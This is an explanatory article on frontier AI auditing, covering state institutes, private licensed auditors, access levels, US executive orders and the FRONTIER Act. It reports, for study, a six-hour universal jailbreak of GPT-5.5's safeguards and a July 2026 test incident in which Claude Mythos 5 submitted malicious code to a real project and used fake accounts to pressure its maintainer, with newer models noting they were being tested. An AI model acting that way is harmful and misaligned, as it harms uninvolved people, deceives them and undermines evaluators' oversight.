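# Who should audit frontier AI models: state institutes, private evaluators or evaluation services

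## What a frontier AI audit is and who carries one out

In a frontier AI audit, an outside body checks a frontier model developer's claims about safety and security, and the systems and practices behind them, against a stated standard. It then reaches a conclusion that people outside the company can use. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Some laws define these models by the computing power used to train them, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Accountants have examined company finances in a comparable way since the nineteenth century, but the practice is very new in AI, and most of what people call AI auditing is narrower testing.

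Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do most of that testing, on their own models. State institutes are government bodies that test frontier models, chiefly for serious risks to security and public safety. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Research evaluators are nonprofits or research-led organisations that design and run their own tests. METR, for example, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) are on track to lose control of them. Commercial firms sell specialist work, such as Irregular's tests of hacking ability, or evaluation services, which run standardised or automated tests on many models for clients.

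### Evaluation, red teaming, audit and review

*Assessing AI*, a survey by Bogen (2025) for the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, found people using "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Bogen warned that the parties then expect different things from the same exercise.

An evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its defences hold. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main forms. In the cheapest, the model answers a set of questions and a second model grades the answers against a rubric from human experts. In an agent evaluation, the model gets software tools and a longer task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find data hidden in a target computer system. A human uplift study measures whether people do better at a task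 with the model's help than with existing tools such as internet search.

An evaluation produces a narrow measurement. For example, the entry *METR* in an online digest of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reports that METR tested the model before release on an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, where the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. That score holds for that version of the model, that problem and that amount of elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show the most it can do. The same model might score higher with better prompts or further training. To judge danger from a score, someone also needs an account of how the ability would lead to harm, and some assurance that the test measures what its designers say it does (construct validity). The AI Security Institute considers the science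 too young for evaluations to certify any system as safe.

In red teaming, people attack a model to draw out harmful outputs or weak points. Bogen separates two aims that call for different testers. Discovering harms nobody foresaw takes a broad mix of people who are free to test as they choose, while checking whether a particular safeguard holds takes specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. UK AISI's experts sometimes take a model through the set steps of a scenario, such as a specific crime, and sometimes give it a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, to see how far it gets. The work is expensive, so they usually try each scenario only once. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the next attacker may have more skill or time. Brundage and colleagues therefore treat the worst thing testers find as a lower bound on the worst a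 system could do.

An audit examines the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party reviews a company's records, technology, conduct and claims, then vouches that the company's statements are accurate or that it meets a given standard. The work includes evaluation, reading internal documents, interviewing staff and verifying specific claims, such as that a training run used no more computing power than the company reported. An auditor can therefore conclude whether a company does what it says, which can't be determined from test scores alone. The conclusion carries less weight the more the auditor relied on the company's word, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express this. They wrote in January 2026 that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist.

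An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Often the only detailed one is the developer's own safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Thresholds are typically abilities, such as giving a novice real help towards making a biological weapon, and a typical response is to strengthen safeguards before release.

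An evaluation review is an outside check of whether an evaluation's design and results support the conclusion drawn from them. The reviewer may run no tests. Buck, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguished generating facts from analysing evidence in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. UK AISI generates facts when it measures a dangerous capability, as does a security firm when it tries to break into a developer's network. METR analysed evidence, most of which Anthropic had assembled, when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Buck suspects that the two tasks require very different skills, doubts that one organisation should do both, and finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* combine them. The two do overlap in practice, as Brundage and colleagues count METR's sabotage review among the first audits at the lowest of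 their four levels.

### What evaluators examine, and how far they can see

Capabilities are what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to, such as write working malware or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. Tendencies are what a model is inclined to do when it has a choice. Apollo Research, a research evaluator, tests for one such tendency, scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its users did not set. Safeguards are measures to stop people from misusing a dangerous capability, such as refusals, filters and account monitoring.

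Testing a model's capabilities requires the opposite set-up from testing its safeguards. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator has to keep the safeguards from interfering, ideally by using a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. To find out whether the safeguards work, the evaluator needs the version that customers will use. If a developer reports that "the model did not help" with a dangerous task, the model may have lacked the ability or may have refused, and the two call for very different precautions.

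Finally, an audit can examine how the developer itself makes safety decisions, how it uses models that it never releases, and how well it protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 outside assessors worked mostly on capabilities, increasingly on tendencies, and comparatively rarely on safeguards or the organisation. They argue that this leaves a large gap, because a thief can steal a thoroughly tested model, and a system can do damage inside the company that built it.

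What an evaluator can establish about a model also depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and see outputs, as any customer could, for example by asking a chatbot a thousand chemistry questions and marking the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. An evaluator might read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning the model writes before answering, and find a statement that the exercise is a test. White-box access covers the full internals, including the weights, so an evaluator can train the model a little further and see whether an ability it seemed to lack appears.

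Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer made and deployed the model, such as training data, source code and the results of internal tests. They also describe an arrangement just short of white-box access, in which an evaluator can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it. These categories are not quite settled, since Casper and colleagues treat the ability to train a model further as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list it under outside-the-box access.

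Evaluators who rely on black-box tests alone see only a model's answers to the questions they thought to ask. A model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so these evaluators can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger. Yet most outside evaluators in January 2026 had black-box access and little else, according to Brundage and colleagues.

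### From GPT-4 to the state institutes

The kind of outside testing before release that people now debate goes back to GPT-4. Before launching that model in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team looked for signs that the model could gain resources and power on its own. The testers could not train the model further and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that a reliable judgement would require both further training and the final version.

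Governments followed within the year. The UK opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, it was the first such institute with public backing. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* reports that the Biden administration created the US institute the same month. Within about a year, the UK institute had published test results for four large language models, tested several others before their release, and begun setting up joint testing with the US institute.

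In a 2024 statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude and had not claimed to provide meaningful oversight. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Nobody had formally expected its findings to inform a release decision. METR described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations and said its first priority was the science of evaluation, which other bodies could then use in their audits.

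The choice of word matters because a customer or legislator who hears that a nonprofit "audited" a model will assume that the nonprofit could have warned the public about problems, and will take its silence as good news. Under METR's contracts at the time, its silence was not evidence either way. Financial auditors have long struggled with a milder version of this problem, which they call the expectations gap. The public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while the auditor promises only reasonable assurance.

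Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* directed it towards weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and away from bias and freedom of speech, although the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change. The American one became CAISI on 3 June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made it the industry's main point of contact with the federal government for testing, under voluntary agreements, and added assessing rival countries' systems to its tasks. The American institute's name has since changed again. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (November 2026) reported that the federal government now uses "super intelligence"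 in place of "artificial intelligence", and an Associated Press story that month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Nearly all the literature on auditing uses the older name, CAISI.

### One release, step by step

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 illustrates the process, which starts with the developer. Its staff test successive versions of a model during and after training and compare the results with the thresholds in the developer's safety framework.

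Outside evaluators rarely start more than a few weeks before launch. Two state institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, have both tested OpenAI and Anthropic models at this stage. Because time is short, UK AISI has set out a tiered plan, which it presents as an ideal still in progress. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying jump in ability, evaluators spend another week or two on manual work, including some expert red teaming. A large jump, or an alarming result from the manual work, would justify several weeks of full red teaming and possibly an uplift study.

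Research evaluators and commercial firms both test models in the period before release. METR tested the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, and gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August. Irregular assessed the model's hacking abilities and published its account on 7 August, the day of the launch. METR had not been able to speak publicly about GPT-4, but it published a report on GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed the text. According to METR's Lucas Sato, the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist" (points on which METR had asked the company for confirmation), some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought such a review reasonable for a document that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

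When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, its own report on the model that includes the results of safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has a section on METR's evaluation. Developers decide what to include, and practice varies a good deal. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testers without naming them. Brundage and colleagues compare the system card to a company's financial statements, which the company prepares and an independent auditor then checks, but most system cards receive no such check.

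Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it, so commercial services and academics don't need special permission. UK AISI also tests models after release. But developers keep changing their products, often without giving outsiders early access to the new version, so a finding may describe a system that customers no longer use.

At every point before the launch, the outsiders in this sequence took part because the developer let them. Governments have been slow to change that. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the US framework for testing frontier models, completed the month before by the White House, was voluntary and still unpublished. The dispute over who should audit frontier AI is therefore about auditors' powers as well as their skills. An audit requires running tests, examining the company, and judging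 whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. Different bodies could do these jobs, and it is unsettled which of them, if any, should be able to demand access, embed evaluators in a developer, publish without its consent, or delay a release.

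## The case for testing by state institutes

Supporters of state testing argue that governments have knowledge that testers need. To judge whether a model would really help someone make a chemical weapon, an evaluator needs to understand how such people work and where they usually fail, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The AI Security Institute calls this groundwork risk modelling, which means tracing how something a model can do, such as writing a certain kind of code, could lead to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Detailed risk models often draw on highly sensitive information about methods of attack and the people who might use them. An intelligence service can share such information with another part of government far more easily than with a nonprofit or a startup. A state body can also classify its tests, so that developers can't train their models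 on the questions.

This argument applies to only some of what auditors test. Governments have no comparable secret information about whether a language model will deceive the people supervising it, so a state institute starts with roughly the same knowledge of that subject as everyone else.

A state institute also has nothing to sell, and its budget doesn't come from the company whose model it tests. The AI Security Institute points out that freedom from commercial interest matters in choosing which risks to examine as well as in grading the results. A paying client can leave an awkward risk out of the contract, and even an honest contractor will then miss it.

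When a company releases a model that can break into corporate networks, most of the people at risk have never dealt with that company. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that no frontier developer should decide whether to release such a model. A government can at least claim a mandate to decide. In Britain, a minister answers to Parliament for the institute's work, whereas METR's board is not elected.

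A government can also act on worrying test results in ways that a private tester can't. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, officials can start repairing their own networks and brief allied governments before the model goes on sale. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum of understanding early on, partly for this reason. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access to American organisations and to UK AISI. Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried about being at a disadvantage. A country with a competent institute seems to get access to models that other allies don't get.

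### How the British institute works

UK AISI tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. In its first year it concentrated on the systems most likely to match or pass the best then available, which it identified partly by estimating from the computing power used to build them. The institute acknowledged that this approach could miss a dangerous system. It would prefer to test at several points in a model's life, such as when a developer connects the model to web search or lets customers train it further, because either change can bring out abilities that earlier tests didn't find.

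Its priorities then were chemical and biological misuse, hacking, models that act on their own, safeguards, and effects on society such as the manipulation of people's beliefs. In 2025 the government shifted the emphasis towards security.

Within each area, the institute tries to build its tests around a particular kind of attacker. If the worry is a novice, the prompts should read like a novice's, and evaluators may take them from recorded conversations. Hacking tests have to cover many specialities because the institute found that a model's performance varied greatly between them, so a poor score in one gives little reassurance about the rest. When an ability is too dangerous to test directly, the institute uses a safer stand-in task and asks experts in the field whether success at it indicates that ability.

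A raw score means little without a comparison, so the institute also gives the tasks to human experts or novices, or to other leading models. To bring out a model's full abilities, its staff try different prompts, connect the model to software tools, train it further and try to get past its safeguards. They don't score the model on the tasks they use for this tuning, because that would make it look more capable than it is. But the institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out what a determined attacker might.

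The institute publishes results for some models and has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Its risk models are harder to publish because they contain the sensitive information that justified having a state tester. The institute hopes eventually to decide before each test which results would count as crossing a danger threshold. This would make its findings much harder to explain away, but it had only begun the work when it described the plan.

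### GPT-5.5 and the six-hour jailbreak

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows both the value and the limits of this kind of testing. UK AISI found that the model was the most capable in the world at individual hacking tasks and could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had chosen not to release Mythos, which had similar abilities, to the public. OpenAI put a version of GPT-5.5 on general sale and relied on safeguards under which the model would refuse worrying requests from anyone OpenAI had not vetted.

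The safety of the release therefore depended heavily on whether the safeguards worked. UK AISI's experts tested them and within six hours found a universal jailbreak, a general way round the safeguards. OpenAI then made changes and, according to the company, its own external red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak the company had verified. But UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so its evidence was about safeguards that OpenAI had since altered.

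The episode partly supports the case for state testing. Experts with no stake in the launch found a serious weakness, and the company responded to it. But checking the repair required access to the repaired version and enough time to attack it, and UK AISI had no power to insist on either. Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He acknowledged that OpenAI had other defences, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts, but outsiders could not check how well those worked either.

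The six hours are also hard to interpret because they measure specialists' effort. An ordinary criminal might need far longer, or might get the method from someone who had already found it.

### The American institute and Executive Order 14409

CAISI also works through agreements with companies. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Specialists from several agencies take part, concentrating on hacking and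 on biological and chemical weapons.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identified two limits of the earlier agreements, which didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the leading role in a new testing process to other agencies. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical order in late May. That draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, according to press reports cited by TechTarget, but the final order gave it up to 30.

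*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is above the threshold and therefore a "covered frontier model". CAISI doesn't appear in the order, and the agencies need only consult the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

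A developer that chooses to take part first asks the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government select those partners together. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These steps would give defenders a head start on anyone who might use the model, or one like it, to attack.

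The order is a sensible plan for preparing, but it doesn't set up an audit. Its benchmarks determine which models are covered, but it sets no safety level that a model must reach and requires nobody to conclude that a release is acceptable. It also gives no one the power to stop a release, because section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence or any other form of advance permission. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could give expert help with a biological weapon would not be covered.

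### An unpublished framework

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed on 3 August that the Trump administration had finished the voluntary framework. Officials went through it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details.

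Some of the contents reached the press anyway. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models, which others can't download, and only if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from various parts of the administration would review it, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to the planned release, which would avoid the problem METR had with GPT-4.

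The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it, and the government has since resisted releasing it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had also called for publication. The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

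Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the 30 October refusal covered all 30 records the government had found, 60 pages in total. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access to a covered model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were approving partners while they were still writing the rules. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

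### Objections and replies

Critics of state testing say that it depends on the companies' consent. The Congressional Research Service warned that EO 14409 could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. Needing consent also limits what testers can do once they have access, as it did in the GPT-5.5 case.

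Supporters can reply that voluntary testing has spread further than many people expected, since CAISI now has agreements with five leading developers. In return, companies get benefits such as closer security collaboration with the government. Congress could also make testing compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers assessment and security testing of frontier models. In July the Congressional Research Service still listed both as proposals. However, a testing requirement wouldn't by itself make CAISI permanent. To do that, Congress would have to write the institute's duties and powers into law.

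Events in June 2026 suggested that American oversight was not entirely voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. A note by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

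OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 during those weeks. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a wider release.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the export controls contradict the order's promise not to create a licence. Legally that goes too far, because Section 3(c) restricts only what officials may do under that section, and another clause of the order leaves the departments' existing powers intact. But the Center's practical point is good, because a company that has just seen the government shut off a rival's product will find it hard to refuse a request.

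The June events also show how crude the government's powers are. Officials could ask a company to cooperate, or use export law to cut off access so broadly that every customer lost the product. They had no established procedure for delaying a release by two weeks while someone tested a fix, which is roughly what the GPT-5.5 case called for. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested that it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

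The deeper objection is to political control, because a government can favour some companies and punish others. The Trump administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Department of Defense had labelled a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other, or holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but the worry is that nobody outside the government could tell if it did.

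Supporters of state testing can accept most of this, because the argument is more about unchecked power than about testing. The Center thinks the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power with limits, including mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

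The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Under EO 14409, the director of the NSA has authority over both the standard and the decision about which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The centres already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement would guard against technical errors better than against political pressure, since the Department of Defense sponsors some of the centres and would choose the assessors.

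Secrecy makes the political problem worse. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy complained that the executive was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release their products. Classifying the benchmarks is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability would help attackers and be easy for developers to train for. Hiding the rules of procedure is much harder to justify. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By October the government was claiming a national security exemption for the framework.

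Secrecy also weakens the argument about allies. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, and other countries can't be sure while the text is unpublished. If the framework does prevent sharing, an American rule could cut UK AISI off from the models it most needs to test.

State institutes are also vulnerable to changes of leadership. In spring 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, then reversed the decision before he had finished joining. Chris Fall, who had led the Department of Energy's Office of Science, got the job instead. A change of president can have larger effects. Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and CAISI later got a new name and new priorities.

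The institute's work has nonetheless survived. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden administration, and it signed up three more companies within weeks of the trouble over the director. Its defenders can cite this as evidence that the technical work is more stable than the politics around it. But the institute also rewrote its older agreements to suit the new administration, and outsiders can't easily tell what it gave up.

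### The incident of July 2026

State testing can also create risks. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that no harm had resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published the same month, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

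UK AISI later replayed the scenario to find out why it happened. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often, even though the same model often rated such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also more often mentioned being in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

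The conditions that made this test dangerous also make a test of ability informative. Evaluators remove the safeguards, and they connect the model to the internet because attackers will. A sealed environment is safer but less realistic. CAISI's agreements also allow for models with the safeguards removed, so its testers face the same choice between safety and realism. The Congressional Research Service raised a related concern about EO 14409, that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would give hostile hackers a target.

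None of this is a reason to prefer testing by companies, whose models have caused similar incidents. UK AISI published an investigation of its own failure, as one would hope of a public body. But both published accounts come from parties to the incident, the tester and the company that built the model.

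## The case for licensed private auditors

Some people who doubt that governments can do the testing themselves still want governments to control who does it. Under their plan, the state would license and supervise private auditors, which could be companies or nonprofits. Financial auditing already works roughly this way. Accounting firms examine companies' books, while public authorities set the rules and punish negligent auditors.

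Private firms are freer than government departments to match the salaries of frontier developers, where people who can audit a frontier model could usually work instead. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep such experts in large numbers, and that they adapt slowly when the design of models changes. UK AISI is a partial counterexample, since its experts bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards within six hours, but few countries have a comparable institute.

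Supporters also expect competition to improve the tests, because rival auditors have a reason to look for better methods. A law that prescribed one testing method would soon fall behind the technology. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

Private auditing would also partly answer the objection about political control. Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 that it would spread oversight among institutions with different weaknesses. The American government's treatment of Anthropic that June strengthened their argument.

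Other industries have long relied on private checks. Underwriters Laboratories tests consumer products, and manufacturers pay for its certificate because buyers avoid goods without one. Financial auditors routinely read a company's most sensitive records and publish a conclusion without publishing the records. Private auditing has also failed badly, as in the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on regulators who let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. They therefore want a supervised market, in which governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise them, and penalise misleading audits.

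### Auditing the whole company

The scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out broad social changes, such as the gradual loss of skills that people hand over to AI. It concentrates on models whose weights the developer keeps private, since anyone can examine published weights.

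Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one product can give a false picture of the rest. A developer usually has many models at once, including research versions, models for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might rightly conclude that the main chatbot is under good control and never see the riskier model that staff use every day. The finding may also no longer apply if the company connects the model to a new tool or loosens a filter after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, since a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out in pieces when other software directs it through a series of steps.

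The auditor therefore needs to study the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal a large undisclosed training run, and interviews can show that staff routinely skip a procedure that seems adequate as written.

All this requires access to information that companies guard closely. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where a small team reads the other side's secrets in a "clean room" and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. The auditors' methods need protection too, so the developer shouldn't be able to watch the tests. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding, as financial auditors do in some circumstances.

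### The four AI Assurance Levels

Because not every audit can go this deep, Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Outputs and chain of thought from several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability, and the documents contain no glaring gaps |
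| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, staff from several departments | The company ran its tests as it described and followed its release rules in the areas sampled |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full internals of all models, and any system, decision or relevant employee | The company has no hidden training run above an agreed size |
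| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections and surprise visits | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried hard to cheat |

At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. After three weeks of testing, the auditor might report finding no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The audit would miss an ability that only skilled elicitation brings out, and it provides little evidence about the company's other models.

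An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence, for example by repeating a sample of the developer's evaluations. The auditor also confirms that the model under test is the one customers use. This should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody at the company is lying.

Only the top two levels are meant to deal with lying. At AAL-3, auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them and account for its computing power, and someone other than the company has to pay them. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control inspections. Several mutually independent teams check the same facts, engineers destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues envision using this level to verify, for example, a safety agreement between the United States and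 China. They expect that a government would have to provide security clearances and enforcement, so auditing at this level would be partly public.

They think all frontier AI should get at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. The leading companies could be defined as those that, in the past year, had produced a system no more than three months behind the best available at the time. They don't say who should eventually face the higher levels. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, each only if someone invested in it.

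An obvious weakness of the recommendation is that the audit proposed for the leading developers in the near term probably wouldn't detect a deliberate effort to hide a problem, even though these developers have the most to gain from hiding one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the methods for doing better don't exist yet. Brundage's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, organisations that could expect work from such a system.

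### How the FRONTIER Act would license auditors

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to write this plan into American law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone version of part of the broader Great American AI Act.

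The bill places more duties on larger developers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as "large" if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A large developer must publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to check whether the developer follows it. The third party must have relevant expertise and no financial stake in the developer, but it doesn't need a licence.

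Licensing applies to auditors of "very large" developers, which have revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Each such developer must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Department of Commerce. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant submits a plan that covers its tests, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

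The conditions for keeping a licence are unusually strict. The Under Secretary must revoke it if the IVO's methods become obsolete or a model the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. In the second case, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to make.

An IVO has a harder job than the yearly compliance auditor because it judges whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. The developer must give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO must report any important limits on its access. This access would allow at least an AAL-2 audit, in the terms of Brundage and colleagues.

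The IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the version officials read. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to say whether that is enough. A redacted copy of the report goes on the developer's website.

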